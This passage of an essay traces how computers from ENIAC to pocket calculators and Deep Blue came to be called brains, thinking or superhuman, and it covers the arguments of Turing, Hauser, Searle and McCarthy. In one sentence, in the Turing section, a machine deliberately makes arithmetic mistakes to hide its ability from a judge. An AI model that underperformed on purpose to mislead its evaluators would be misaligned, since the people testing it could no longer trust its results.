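In *From digital to analog and back* (1996), Tympas argued that calling calculating devices brains led directly to the claims people made for electronic computers after the Second World War. Because the public had heard such devices called brains for decades, he believes, few people objected when journalists called the computer a thinking machine. He later found the same language used for every earlier kind of calculating device he studied, including the slide rule, which people called "brainy". He also linked this language to the way employers took over the labour of people who calculated, much as Schaffer did with Babbage.

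The Atlanta story is weak evidence for the first part of this argument, because by 1948 the electronic computer had been famous for two years and the reporter might have borrowed the phrase. The headlines of 1927, 1928 and 1931 are much better evidence. They also complicate Daston's view that people did not call calculating machines intelligent, since journalists were calling some of them brains while the women who operated desk calculators got little credit for their intelligence. Wilson, in *The Ghost in the Machine*, traces the comparison of computers with brains to research after the war, but he is writing about computer scientists, who may have started making the comparison later than newspapers did.

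### The announcement of ENIAC

ENIAC, the Electronic Numerical Integrator and Computer, could do many kinds of calculation. Engineers at the University of Pennsylvania built it for the US Army, which needed firing tables faster than two differential analysers and about 200 human computers could produce them. The machine weighed 30 tons and contained nearly 18,000 vacuum tubes. It was ready only after the war, and the army made it public in February 1946.

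Martin (1995), in *ENIAC*, quotes the mathematician Arthur Burks, who demonstrated the machine to reporters. ENIAC added 5,000 numbers in one second, then calculated the path of a shell that would take 30 seconds to reach its target. The shell calculation took human computers three days, a differential analyser half an hour and ENIAC 20 seconds. The army's human computers used desk calculators, so even this comparison was between ENIAC and people using slower machines.

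In its press release, the War Department (1946) called ENIAC a "mathematical robot" and reported that its first problem would have taken a trained person 100 years. ENIAC had finished it in two weeks. Only two hours of this was electronic computing, and the rest was spent reviewing the results and on details of operation. The *New York Herald Tribune* used the two-hour figure in its headline, "Electronic 'Brain' Computes 100-Year Problem in 2 Hours", and several other papers printed something similar. If a working year is 2,000 hours, ENIAC was 100,000 times as fast as one person based on the two hours of computing, or 2,500 times as fast based on the full two weeks, counted as 80 working hours. The two-week figure is a better guide to how long a scientist would have waited for an answer.

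Some newspapers compared the machine with Albert Einstein. The *Philadelphia Evening Bulletin* said it "Thinks Faster than Einstein". The comparison was odd, because Einstein was famous for original ideas, not quick sums. The War Department had warned reporters that the machine could not think creatively and that it made mathematicians more necessary than ever, since someone had to analyse each problem and set up the sequence of operations. The *New York Journal-American* passed on the warning and added that the world still needed minds like Einstein's, but ran the story under a headline about a "Robot Brain".

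John Mauchly, one of ENIAC's two inventors, made the same point in an October 1946 reply to a schoolchild who had written about using a computer for an algebra problem. He said that a calculating machine does not know how to do algebra, only arithmetic, and that a person must first work out which arithmetic it should do. ENIAC thus took the place of the lowest tier of workers in Prony's division of labour.

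### The British argument over "electronic brain"

The argument was more public in Britain. Douglas Hartree, a mathematician and physicist, had gone to Pennsylvania to try ENIAC and described it soberly in *Nature* in October 1946. He had good reason to welcome the machine, since the War Department's press release had used his 15 years of calculations on the structure of the atom as an example of the drudgery it could remove. But when *The Times* of London ran an article headed "An Electronic Brain" on 1 November, he wrote to object, and the newspaper printed his letter under a heading that called the phrase "A Misleading Term". His correction did not catch on. Lord Mountbatten, the former Allied commander in South-East Asia, had also spoken about electronic brains, and on 8 November the *Washington Post* used the headline "Electronic Brain Virtual Reality, Mountbatten Says", meaning that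 such a brain was almost a reality.

The next day Charles Darwin of the National Physical Laboratory, a grandson of the naturalist, announced on BBC radio that Britain would build its own computer, the Automatic Computing Engine. He hoped it would do more than the American machines and "correspond to a rather higher level of the brain". For example, he said, it could do one thing if a calculation's result was greater than 7 and something else if it was not. *Brains, Tortoises, and Octopuses* (Jones, 2016) studies the broadcasts of the period.

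Hartree discussed the same ability on the radio a month later. He thought it fair to say that it gave a machine "a limited amount of judgement", but he still rejected the word "brain", because the person who prepares the instructions has to decide in advance what the machine will do in every case. For example, someone has already decided what the machine should do if a result is more than 7, and the machine does that when the result is 8. Babbage had described this kind of event a century earlier with the words "the engine knows".

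The American Edmund Berkeley, who had spent ten months at Harvard's computing laboratory, took the words literally. In *Giant brains; or, Machines that think*, Berkeley (1949) proposed defining thinking by behaviour, because scientists knew too little about what happens inside a brain to define it that way. By his definition, a person is thinking when they add 12 and 8, read a signpost at a fork in the road and choose a direction, or find 305 Main Street on a map of Kalamazoo. Machines could already do all of these things, and Berkeley concluded, "A machine, therefore, can think." The machine that Bell Laboratories had built for the army, for example, could test whether a number was bigger than 3 and choose its next process accordingly, and it could search a stored list of city blocks for an address.

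Berkeley's argument works only if a task that takes thought when a person does it also takes thought when a machine does it. He defended this by appealing to fairness, writing that if we found a dog or a horse that could add, we would certainly say that it could think. But a dog that could add would probably have other abilities too, and people would be judging it partly on those. His own example of a machine that adds is an ordinary office adding machine, so if adding is enough for thinking, Pascal's brass calculator could also think in the 1640s, which most people would not accept.

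Berkeley reserved the term "mechanical brain" for machines that could handle information, move it automatically from one part to another, and flexibly control the order of their operations. An adding machine doesn't qualify because a person has to direct every step. The four machines that Berkeley described as brains included a differential analyser as well as ENIAC, so he, like the newspapers, used the word for both analogue and digital machines.

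Darwin, Hartree and Berkeley agreed about what these machines could do but differed over what to call it. All three used nearly the same example, a choice that depends on whether a number is above some limit. Berkeley called this thinking because a person who makes such a choice is thinking. Hartree credited whoever had planned the choice.

On the BBC in June 1950, the physicist Donald MacKay explained how computers store numbers and carry out their basic operations, apparently to show that nothing so simple could be a mind. Jones objects that nobody knew what a similar account of the brain's basic operations would look like, and that it might have sounded just as unimpressive. MacKay also complained that a computer's opinions are not its own and that it lacks imagination, which Jones notes is sometimes true of people.

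Geoffrey Jefferson, a brain surgeon and professor at Manchester, set a much higher standard in a 1949 lecture. He would not accept that a machine equalled a brain until it could write a sonnet or a concerto because of thoughts and emotions it had felt, and know that it had written it. Berkeley's definition depends only on behaviour, but even a perfect sonnet would not satisfy Jefferson's, because the machine might have written it without feeling anything. His requirement covers part of what many people mean by a mind, but nobody can check from outside whether it is met, even by other people.

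### Turing on who decides

Turing, who worked on the Automatic Computing Engine, had already suggested why such arguments were so hard to settle. He wrote in a 1948 report that the idea of intelligence is "emotional rather than mathematical", and that whether we regard something as intelligent depends as much on "our own state of mind and training" as on the thing itself (quoted in IEEE Spectrum's *Turing's Error*). On this view, a reporter who saw ENIAC's lights flash and an engineer who had set its switches could agree about everything it did and still disagree about whether it was intelligent. This would also help explain the AI effect, since people can stop calling a machine intelligent when only their understanding of it has changed.

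Turing's remark made the judgement depend partly on the properties of the object, so it need not mean that intelligence is only a matter of opinion. Two years later he proposed a way to make those properties count for more. His 1950 article "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" opens with the question of whether machines can think. He thought that answering it from the ordinary meaning of the words would amount to taking an opinion poll, so he replaced it with a test based on a parlour game. In the game, a man and a woman sit in separate rooms and answer a judge's questions in writing. The man tries to pass as the woman, and the judge has to work out which is which. In Turing's version a computer takes the place of one player, and the question becomes whether the judge can tell it from a person.

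Turing's test does not require a machine to be better than people at anything, and a machine that is much better at something may need to hide it. In Turing's imagined conversation, the judge asks for the sum of 34,957 and 70,764. After about 30 seconds, the reply is 105,621, which is 100 too low. IEEE Spectrum interprets the error as deliberate, since Turing suggests elsewhere in his paper that a machine could introduce mistakes to confuse the judge. ENIAC could do a simple addition in one five-thousandth of a second. Newspapers called it a "brain" because of that speed, but in Turing's game the same speed would have immediately revealed that it was a machine.

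In the same conversation the judge asks for a sonnet, the kind of work Jefferson had demanded, and the machine replies that it never could write poetry, though it does better with a chess problem. Turing answered Jefferson that if we insist on feelings, the only way to be sure that a machine thinks is to be that machine, and the same goes for other people. We usually rely on other people's behavior to assume that they think, and he saw no reason to treat a machine differently. This is a good reply to anyone who claims to know that a machine cannot think. But it does not show that a machine that passes the test has feelings, and someone who cares mainly about feelings could reasonably say that Turing had changed the subject.

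In a BBC talk of May 1951, Turing acknowledged that most scientists probably regarded the phrase "mechanical brain" as a "newspaper stunt". He argued that if a brain is a kind of machine, a digital computer with a suitable program could behave like one, although no existing program made a computer do so. In another talk in the series, Hartree repeated that a computer carries out its instructions "literally and blindly and without thinking".

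### What the public came to believe

Researchers later took the kind of poll that Turing had ruled out. "The Myth of the Awesome Thinking Machine", a 1993 study by the computer scientist Martin, examined the relation between press language and public belief. She developed it in a 1995 article, for which she analysed the headlines of 43 newspaper and 5 journal articles about ENIAC and its successors from 1946 and 1947. The recurring nouns were brain, robot, human, calculator and computer, and journalists attributed speed, intelligence, infallibility and consciousness to the machines. A few reports were restrained. *Scientific American* called ENIAC an "Electronic Calculator", and the *Washington News* explained that such "super-brains" could not actually think.

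Martin compared this language with surveys from 1963, 1971, 1981 and 1991. In all of them a significant number of people still saw computers as "awesome thinking machines". They agreed, for example, that computers can think like a human being, that there is no limit to what computers can do, and that they are strange and frightening. Martin concludes that the press had shaped these beliefs, and that they led first to unrealistic hopes and later to disappointment. She also cites research suggesting that the beliefs may have slowed the acceptance of computers at work.

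The survey answers closely match the headlines, but this does not prove that the headlines caused the beliefs. The articles Martin studied came from a collection of court documents, and she assumed that they were typical. She had no survey from before 1946 for comparison, and if Tympas is right, many people were already used to hearing about mechanical brains by then. By 1963 they had also seen years of films, advertisements and science fiction. The survey statements also mix mistaken beliefs, such as that computers have no limits, with feelings, such as finding computers strange and frightening.

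Cartoonists used the idea of the electronic brain. Penn State's account of research by a scholar named Yood describes a cartoon in which an angry boss tells an employee that the firm has an electronic brain to do the thinking. Yood suggests that the metaphor helped people make sense of computers but also made them fear for their jobs. Business machine makers responded with a publicity campaign against the idea that the electronic brain destroyed jobs, and they also testified before Congress.

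The objections may also have helped to keep the phrase in use. *Imagining the Thinking Machine* finds that sceptics drew more attention to the idea of a thinking machine, because controversies get more space in newspapers and scientific debates than undisputed claims. Hartree's letter is a small example, since it gave *The Times* a reason to print "electronic brain" in a second headline.

People can call a machine a brain without believing that it thinks. In everyday Mandarin, for example, the usual word for a computer is *diànnǎo*, literally "electric brain". According to Language Log's *Electronic brain* (2022), the word is attributed to Fan Kuanling, a Taiwanese computer expert who used it in a 1965 book.

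## The pocket calculator: better than people at arithmetic, but does it think?

Most people would agree that a pocket calculator is better at arithmetic than they are. It is harder to say when calculators became superhuman, because the people best at arithmetic kept beating them for longer than one might expect.

### Contests between people and calculators

In November 1946, nine months after the US Army unveiled ENIAC, the army newspaper *Stars and Stripes* sponsored a contest in Tokyo between an electric desk calculator and an abacus, a frame of sliding beads. Thomas Wood, an army private who had won a competition to find the best calculator operator in Japan, used the calculator. Kiyoshi Matsuzaki, an abacus champion from the savings bureau of the postal ministry, used the abacus. *The Japanese Abacus* (Kojima, 1954) lists the results.

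| Task | Heats won by the abacus | Heats won by the calculator | First heat: abacus | First heat: calculator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding 50 numbers of 3 to 6 digits | 2 | 0 | 1 min 15 s | 2 min 0 s |
| Five subtractions | 2 (one undecided) | 0 | 1 min 0 s | 1 min 30 s |
| Five multiplications | 1 | 2 | 1 min 45 s | 2 min 22 s |
| Five divisions | 2 | 1 | 1 min 37 s | 1 min 48 s |
| A mixture of all four | 1 | 0 | 1 min 21 s | 1 min 27 s |

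Matsuzaki won four of the five categories and may have deserved the fifth, multiplication. In the first multiplication heat, both men got four answers right and Matsuzaki finished 37 seconds sooner, but the table lists Wood as the winner. Either the table contains a misprint or the judges used a rule that Kojima doesn't explain. A newspaper caption, *Ancient Machine Wins*, put the abacus about 30 seconds ahead on average, but by Kojima's times the average lead was about 17 seconds.

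The abacus did best at addition, probably because Wood had to type in every digit. Fifty numbers of three to six digits come to roughly 225 digits, so Wood typed about two digits a second for two minutes, and typing must have taken nearly all of that time. On an abacus, entering a number also adds it. The operator also works from left to right, and can start adding 753 on hearing "seven hundred".

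Multiplication gives a machine more to do for each digit typed. Typing two five-digit numbers takes 10 key presses, but multiplying them by hand involves 25 pairs of digits. For two eight-digit numbers, the counts are 16 and 64. This fits an estimate that Kojima quotes from the Abacus Committee of the Japan Chamber of Commerce and Industry. The committee thought a top abacus operator would beat the machine when the two numbers had up to about ten digits in total, draw level at ten to twelve, and fall further behind with each extra digit. It also claimed that top operators were twice as fast as the machine at addition, whereas Matsuzaki was only about one and a half times as fast. The committee licensed abacus operators, so it had some reason to overstate their speed.

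Matsuzaki was much more skilled than the average person. Kojima estimates that a top-grade licence took about two years of daily practice, and in 1965 only about 5,000 of the 55,000 people who tried for one succeeded. Matsuzaki also had a tool, the abacus, but the best operators can manage without one by picturing the beads. In 1952 a master operator called Yoshio Kojima added ten ten-digit numbers this way in 13.6 seconds. Typing them at Wood's speed would have taken about 50 seconds.

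If typing time counts, calculators had not overtaken the best humans at addition by 1952, and they may still not have, since people can't type much faster on a pocket calculator than Wood did. ENIAC was already far ahead of everyone in 1946 if we count only the time after the numbers are in the machine. Toshio Kashio, who later helped found the calculator company Casio, read about the Tokyo contest in a newspaper. He was more intrigued by the losing machine, according to Literary Hub's *How Complex Math and Human Innovation Created the Calculator*.

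A more famous victory came three decades later, in January 1977, when the Indian performer Shakuntala Devi found the 23rd root of a 201-digit number at Southern Methodist University in Dallas. The root was 546,372,891, which gives the 201-digit number when 23 copies of it are multiplied together. Devi took 50 seconds, and Live Science's *'Human Computer' Shakuntala Devi Dies at 83* reports that a Univac computer took 62.

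Magnusson (2016) argues in *Shakuntala Devi* that Devi did not beat a computer, because she and the Univac were solving different problems. The Univac had raised a nine-digit number to the 23rd power to create the question. Devi took the 23rd root of the result, which is much easier for someone who knows that the answer is a whole number.

A smaller problem shows why. In 1988 the psychologist Arthur Jensen asked Devi for the cube root of 61,629,875. If a whole number's cube ends in 5, the number also ends in 5. The cube of 400 is 64,000,000, which is slightly too big, so the answer must be just under 400 and end in 5, which makes it 395. Devi solved this and a second problem almost before Jensen's wife could start the stopwatch, though Jensen had needed much longer with a calculator.

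A similar method works for the 23rd root. The last four digits of the long number determine the last four of the answer, and an expert can memorise which go with which. The first six digits give the first five of the answer using logarithms, because taking a 23rd root only means dividing the logarithm by 23. The other 191 digits aren't needed. This is Magnusson's reconstruction, since Devi never revealed her method. It would still take a formidable memory and great accuracy, but a computer programmed with the same method would have found the answer easily.

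The 50 seconds may also leave out most of her working time. The Logical Indian's *Shakuntala Devi the Human Computer* reports that a professor took four minutes to write the number on the board. If Devi was watching, she could have done the hardest part before anyone started timing her.

Retellings have exaggerated Devi's victory. Smithsonian Magazine's *Math Prodigy Shakuntala Devi, the Human Computer, Dies at 83* says the computer finished 30 seconds after her, and a University of Oxford page says she outperformed "contemporary computers", though her victory was over a single Univac.

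Another of Devi's feats is a fairer comparison with a pocket calculator. In 1980 she multiplied two 13-digit numbers in 28 seconds. That included the time she took to say the 26-digit answer, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Shakuntala Devi and other 'human calculators'*. An ordinary pocket calculator of the period could not have displayed all 26 digits.

### Hauser's argument that calculators think

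However fast a calculator is, we can still ask whether it thinks. The philosopher Larry Hauser gave a short argument that it does, first at a conference in 1991 and then in a journal in 1993, where the computer scientist William Rapaport replied. *Why Isn't My Pocket Calculator a Thinking Thing?* (Hauser and Rapaport, 2005) collects the exchange. Hauser calls his calculator Cal and argues:

1. Calculating is thinking.
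2. Cal calculates.
3. Therefore, Cal thinks.

Hauser expects most people to accept both premises and reject the conclusion. To do that consistently, they have to show that "calculates" or "thinks" changes its meaning within the argument. Hauser considers four things that Cal might lack. He requires every proposed test of thinking to apply to people as well as machines, and he rejects any test that implies that people do not think, or that we could never tell whether they do.

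One objection is that Cal does not really calculate because it is not conscious, so adding 2 and 9 does not feel like anything to it. Hauser replies that we can't observe other people's consciousness either. If we relied on consciousness to decide who thinks, we would have to doubt that other people do. We don't doubt it, so we must be relying on something else. Turing had answered Jefferson in much the same way.

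This shows that consciousness is hard to use as a test, but it could still be part of what thinking is. John Searle, the philosopher who invented the Chinese room, had already made this point against a similar reply in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (Searle, 1980). He wrote that the problem is what we attribute to other people when we say they have mental states, not how we know they have them. Searle also thought that we credit apes and dogs with minds partly because they are made of similar stuff to us, which isn't true of a calculator.

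The objection that a machine can only do what we tell it goes back to Lovelace and Babbage. Hauser asks how we know people are any freer. If the evidence is that we feel free, we again have no way to check anyone else. If we don't count that feeling as evidence, we can't even be sure about ourselves. Rapaport adds that calculators can do things nobody deliberately built into them. On many models, pressing 3, then ×, then = several times gives successive powers of 3, and the manual often doesn't mention it.

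Hauser takes more seriously the objection that Cal can only calculate, whereas a mind has many connected abilities. He imagines a laptop programmed to do the same sums as Cal by the same procedure. It would be odd to say that the laptop calculates and Cal doesn't just because the laptop can also run other programs. Anyone who demands further abilities should explain which ones, how many and why. The example is convincing as an argument that Cal calculates, but less convincing as an argument that Cal thinks, because few people would say that an ordinary laptop thinks either.

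The remaining objection is that Cal doesn't understand its symbols. The figure 2 stands for a number to the person who presses the key, but perhaps not to the machine. The philosopher Fred Dretske proposed that when a person says "dog", the word refers to dogs because seeing and hearing real dogs can prompt it, and that computers lack such connections. Hauser answers that someone blind from birth can still know that fire engines are red. Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, wrote books full of words for things she could neither see nor hear.

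Numbers are an even harder case for Dretske, since nobody can see or hear the number two. At most, he could require that Cal be able to count something, and Hauser suggests that it could count key presses or the steps of its own procedure. Rapaport objects that an ordinary pocket calculator can't do this, but he thinks it is enough that the machine connects the figures on its keys with the numbers stored inside it. He admits that this is a very limited kind of understanding. Cal does not know what adding is, and it can't set itself a problem or interpret the answer.

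### Which premise is in dispute

Rapaport's reply, *Because Mere Calculating Isn't Thinking* (1993), distinguishes two meanings of "thinking". In the minimal sense, anything with at least one mental ability thinks. In the maximal sense, a thing must have all or most mental abilities, roughly enough to pass Turing's test. Rapaport accepts that Cal thinks in the minimal sense but finds this unexciting. He rejects premise 1 in the maximal sense, because a machine might do arithmetic and still fail Turing's test, or pass the test without being able to do arithmetic.

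Rapaport also wonders where the minimal sense of thinking would stop applying. If Cal thinks, then it seems that a machine that can only add does too, and perhaps even one that can only add 2 and 3. Next comes a card with a single sum printed on the front and its answer on the back. He feels that we have crossed a boundary somewhere around here, and suggests that it might lie between a device that carries out a procedure and a text that only records the result.

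Hauser denies that "thinks" has two meanings. Lake Michigan contains far more water than a glass does, but both contain water in the same sense. Likewise, people have far more mental abilities than Cal, but he holds that "thinks" means the same thing when applied to either. He adds that the maximal sense would exclude his cat, which could not pass Turing's test but certainly knows where its food bowl is.

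The comparison with water supports Hauser's argument only if "thinks" works like "contains water". It could work more like "rich". Wealth is a matter of degree, and everyone with any money has some, but someone with a single coin is not rich. "Thinks" could likewise have one meaning and still require more than one ability. The threshold could include cats and exclude calculators, although anyone who set it there would still have to justify it.

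So Hauser and Rapaport disagree about premise 1. Hauser considers it obvious, and Hobbes, who thought reasoning was a kind of adding and subtracting, would have agreed. But Prony called calculation purely mechanical even when people did it.

Both accept premise 2, but Searle and Dretske do not. Searle wrote that an adding machine understands "exactly nothing", and that when we say it knows how to add, we are speaking metaphorically about a tool that serves our purposes. COVE's *John R. Searle, “What Your Computer Can’t Know”* summarises a later version of the argument, from 2014, in which a machine's answer to 2 + 2 has no significance until a person interprets it. On this view, the person does the calculating and uses the calculator as a tool, as they would use a ruler to measure.

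That seems right for an abacus. In the Tokyo contest, Matsuzaki did the sums and the beads only kept track of them, though newspapers reported that the abacus had beaten the calculator. The claim is less convincing for a calculator, which takes in two numbers and works through every step to the answer. Rapaport counts anything that carries out a procedure for calculating as calculating, which fits the ordinary use of the word.

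### Thermostats with beliefs

McCarthy (1979), in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, argues that we can legitimately say that even a thermostat, which is simpler than a calculator, has beliefs. His thermostat turns the heating off when the room is a degree too warm and on when it is a degree too cold. He gives it three possible beliefs, that the room is too cold, too hot or OK, and one goal, that the room should be OK. He ascribes no beliefs to it about anything else, such as the weather.

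McCarthy considers it legitimate to say that a machine believes something if this tells us the same thing about the machine as it would about a person, and useful if it helps us predict the machine's behaviour or repair it. When the upstairs of his house was too hot, he asked whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed it was cold there. The cause turned out to be a stuck valve. He admits that we can understand a simple thermostat perfectly well without mentioning beliefs, and that he chose the example partly to provoke people who thought such talk was sloppy.

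Searle objected that by this reasoning the thermostat, a "hunk of metal on the wall", has beliefs in the same sense as our spouses and children do, and so do the telephone, the light switch and the adding machine. He held that any study of the mind starts from the premise that people have beliefs and these machines don't. He also warned that if nearly everything has a mind, a theory of mind can no longer explain how minds differ from other things.

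McCarthy answered the warning in *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (McCarthy, 1980). He denied that all machinery has beliefs, and said he did not mean to include telephones, light switches and calculators wholesale. He argued that we should assign beliefs to a system only where they are the best way to express what somebody knows about it. For instance, you can tell a child that a candle held under the thermostat will fool it into thinking the room is too hot. The child can then work out that the heating will go off, without knowing anything about circuits.

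Ascribing beliefs to a calculator doesn't seem to help in the same way. To predict what it will display for 13 × 17, we do the multiplication ourselves, and we learn nothing more by supposing that the calculator believes the answer is 221. It also has no information about its surroundings that a candle could make false. Hauser's argument doesn't depend on whether ascribing beliefs is useful, so a calculator can think by his standard even if it has no beliefs by McCarthy's.

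The philosopher Daniel Dennett had made prediction central to belief several years before McCarthy wrote. *Intentional Systems* (1971) examines systems whose behaviour we can sometimes explain and predict by assigning beliefs to them. According to *Dennett’s Ark* in the London Review of Books, he justifies treating people, animals and sometimes even thermostats as having beliefs and acting rationally on them because this produces the right predictions.

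Dennett's *True Believers* contrasts two views of belief. On the first, having a belief is like having a virus, an objective fact about what is going on inside a person. On the second, it is more like having talent or style, which depends partly on how others interpret what the person does. Searle is close to the first view, since he insists that an observer's attitude can't settle what has a mind. Dennett looks for a position in between. He holds that whether we can predict behavior by attributing beliefs is a matter of fact, but that only someone who looks for beliefs will notice the pattern that makes those predictions work.

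A simple thermostat tests this position because we can predict it just as well from its wiring. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* therefore proposes a further condition, that describing something as wanting things must tie together behaviour that no single mechanism explains. A hungry animal looks for food in many ways, in response to many different signals, and no single chemical process explains them all. We can explain them together by saying that the animal wants food and does what it thinks will provide some. One mechanism explains everything a simple thermostat does, so saying that it wants something adds nothing. A calculator would fail this condition too.

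### "Superhuman but narrow"

The pocket calculator came up again in September 2026, after OpenAI suggested that its new Astra model might mark the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with roughly human ability across most cognitive tasks. Musser pointed out in the *Scientific American* article *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that people had begun to confuse generality with superhuman intelligence, which he treated as separate dimensions. "Pocket calculators are superhuman but narrow", he wrote, whereas the first large language models, the systems behind chatbots, were general despite being "barely articulate".

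The phrase implies that a calculator outperforms people, and Musser goes further by using the calculator to illustrate a high level of intelligence. Searle would object to that, and perhaps Prony would too. Musser does not credit the calculator with generality, just as Peirce did not credit logic machines with it. If level and generality are independent, a calculator that worked a thousand times faster would be just as narrow.

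Musser's phrase leaves open whether a calculator thinks. Hauser could accept it, since he never claimed that Cal had more than one kind of mental ability. Someone who believes that Cal understands nothing could also accept it, as long as "superhuman" refers only to results. The phrase also omits whom the calculator is being compared with. It is true in comparison with almost anyone doing sums without a tool, but in comparison with Matsuzaki it may depend on whether the time includes typing.

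Some researchers would not call a calculator AI, even narrow AI. In 2023, Google DeepMind researchers published a scale of AI ability that puts calculator software at level zero, "No AI".

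## Checkers, chess and Go: superhuman as beating the best player

Checkers, chess and Go have world champions, so anyone who builds a machine to play one of these games can compare it with a single person. It was never clear whom a calculator had to beat, because there is no world champion of arithmetic.

### Why chess seemed to require thought

In a typical chess position a player has about 35 legal moves, and the opponent has about as many replies, so there are nearly two billion ways to play the next three moves for each side. Good players consider only a few of these sequences. They seemed to rely on judgement, and a machine that played well would presumably need it too. In 1958 three pioneers of AI, Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, wrote that anyone who devised a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor".

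In a 1950 paper on programming a computer to play chess, the American mathematician Claude Shannon observed that most people thought skilful chess required thinking. A good chess machine would therefore force them either to admit that a machine could think or to narrow their idea of thinking.

In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter doubted that a program that could only play chess would ever beat everyone. He thought a program that good would have general intelligence, and might turn down a game because it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry.

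### How Deep Blue chose its moves

IBM built Deep Blue to beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. The computer generated its legal moves from the current position, then the opponent's replies, then its own next moves, and so on. It usually searched six to eight moves ahead for each side, and further in lines full of checks and captures. It scored the position at the end of each line by combining thousands of features, such as which pieces were left and how safe the king was. Grandmasters helped the engineers decide how much each feature should count.

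Suppose Deep Blue can play move A or move B, and the opponent has two replies to each. The replies to A lead to positions that score +3 and −5 for Deep Blue, and the replies to B lead to positions that score +1 and 0. Move A could lead to the best result, but a good opponent would choose the reply that leads to −5. The worst result after B is 0, so Deep Blue plays B. The same rule works at any depth if the program assumes that each side always picks its best move.

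The rule also saves work. Once Deep Blue has calculated that B guarantees at least 0, it can abandon A as soon as it finds the reply worth −5, without examining the other replies. Distillations' *Thinking Machines* calls the method brute force and compares it to guessing a neighbour's bank code by trying every number from 0000. The comparison is a little unfair, because Deep Blue could skip many lines, but speed was its main advantage. It examined about 200 million positions a second, while IBM estimated that Kasparov could examine up to three.

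Kasparov won their first match, in February 1996, by 4 points to 2. IBM improved the machine, and Kasparov played it again over six games in New York in May 1997. Kasparov won the first game and Deep Blue the second, and the next three were draws. In the sixth, Kasparov chose an opening he rarely played, Deep Blue sacrificed a knight, and Kasparov resigned after 19 moves. Deep Blue won the match by 3.5 points to 2.5, with each draw counting as half a point.

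Kasparov suspected that a person had helped the machine, partly because a strange move in the first game seemed too desperate for a computer, according to Distillations. Murray Campbell, one of Deep Blue's engineers, explained much later that the program had failed to settle on a best move and had picked one at random, as a safeguard against getting stuck. Visitors to Babbage's house had made a similar mistake when they took a jump he had planned as a sign of a will.

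The 1997 match had only six games, and over the two matches Kasparov scored 6.5 points to Deep Blue's 5.5, although the machine that won in 1997 was stronger than the one that lost in 1996. IBM's team could also study Kasparov's past games and adjust the program between games, while Kasparov had no earlier games by the improved machine to study. IBM then retired Deep Blue, so nobody else had a chance to look for its weaknesses.

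Other programs took several more years to become clearly better than the best players. Vladimir Kramnik, who had taken Kasparov's title, drew a match with the program Deep Fritz in 2002, and Kasparov drew one with Deep Junior in 2003. Kramnik lost to Deep Fritz in 2006. Chess machines became superhuman in 1997 if winning one match against the champion is enough, but probably in the mid-2000s if they must beat the best players consistently.

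### Was Deep Blue intelligent?

On its website for the match, IBM denied that Deep Blue used artificial intelligence and described it as less intelligent than even the stupidest human. IBM had a reason to exaggerate, because it had a computer to advertise, but it also had customers who were nervous about electronic brains.

Kasparov changed his mind about machine intelligence more than once. In a 1989 interview he dismissed the idea that a machine would ever beat him, saying that machines lacked intuition and imagination. After losing a game to Deep Blue in 1996, he wrote in *Time* magazine that he had sensed "a new kind of intelligence" across the table, though an inflexible one. By 2010 he thought that Deep Blue had been intelligent only in the way a programmable alarm clock is.

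After the 1996 match, Hofstadter told the *New York Times*, "My God, I used to think chess required thought." He still considered Kasparov a deep thinker, but concluded that a machine could play chess without deep thinking, just as an aeroplane can fly without flapping its wings. A year later, the computer scientist Drew McDermott used the same comparison in the same newspaper to argue the opposite, writing that to say Deep Blue does not really think about chess is like saying that an aeroplane does not really fly.

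Hofstadter and McDermott were both right about aeroplanes. We use "fly" for anything that travels through the air under control, however it does so. They disagreed about whether "think" works the same way, and Deep Blue's results could not settle that.

Searle adapted the Chinese room to chess in a 1999 book review. In his version, the symbols represent positions and moves, and the room may win without the person inside knowing that a game is going on. Searle held that Deep Blue knew no more than that person, and that Kasparov's real opponents were the engineers and programmers. Hartree had made a similar argument in 1946, crediting a computer's choices to whoever had planned them.

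### Did the critics move the goalposts?

These reactions are a good test of the AI effect, which Pamela McCorduck described in *Machines Who Think*, a history of the field. Whenever somebody got a computer to do something new, such as play good checkers, she wrote, "there was a chorus of critics to say, 'that's not thinking.'" Hofstadter's 1979 book credits the computer scientist Larry Tesler with a shorter version, "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet." Tesler later said that he had defined intelligence, not AI, as whatever machines haven't done yet.

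A field of research might reasonably move on from problems it has solved, as the version about AI suggests. But if intelligence itself is whatever machines can't do, no machine could ever be intelligent.

Critics of machine intelligence have two replies. One is that they had named the missing abilities beforehand, so they had no need to change their criteria later. The other is that chess was a poor proxy for intelligence. Good players usually have other abilities too, and people had assumed a machine would need those abilities to win, but Deep Blue won without them. The table compares what three people said before and after a machine challenged Kasparov.

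| Person | Before | After | Did the standard change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hofstadter | A program that could beat anyone at chess would have general intelligence (1979) | Chess does not require thought (1996) | Yes |
| Kasparov | No machine will beat me, because machines lack intuition and imagination (1989) | Deep Blue was as intelligent as an alarm clock (2010) | Partly |
| Searle | Following rules for symbols is not understanding (1980) | Following rules for chess symbols is not understanding chess (1999) | No |

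Searle's record supports the first reply. His Chinese room argument did not depend on machines playing chess badly, so a win did not threaten it. Deep Blue's win also did not meet Jefferson's 1949 demand for a sonnet written from feeling. But a critic who names an ability in advance has to accept the result if a machine later acquires it. In the 1989 interview, for example, Kasparov asked whether anyone could imagine a machine writing a novel or poetry, and that is no longer hard to imagine.

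Hofstadter did change standards, and so fits the AI effect best, but had a good reason. The 1979 prediction about how a machine would have to win at chess turned out to be false, so winning was no longer proof of intelligence. McCarthy had a related complaint. Researchers had hoped to learn general lessons from chess, as geneticists do from the simple case of fruit flies. McCarthy wrote in 1997 that they had instead behaved like geneticists who spent decades breeding fruit flies to race.

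McCorduck's chorus may also have included different people at different times. Newell, Shaw and Simon, who linked chess to the core of the intellect, were trying to build intelligent machines. Searle, who denied that Deep Blue understood anything, had never accepted their view. If one group sets a test and another rejects the result, opinion as a whole can seem to shift without anyone changing their mind.

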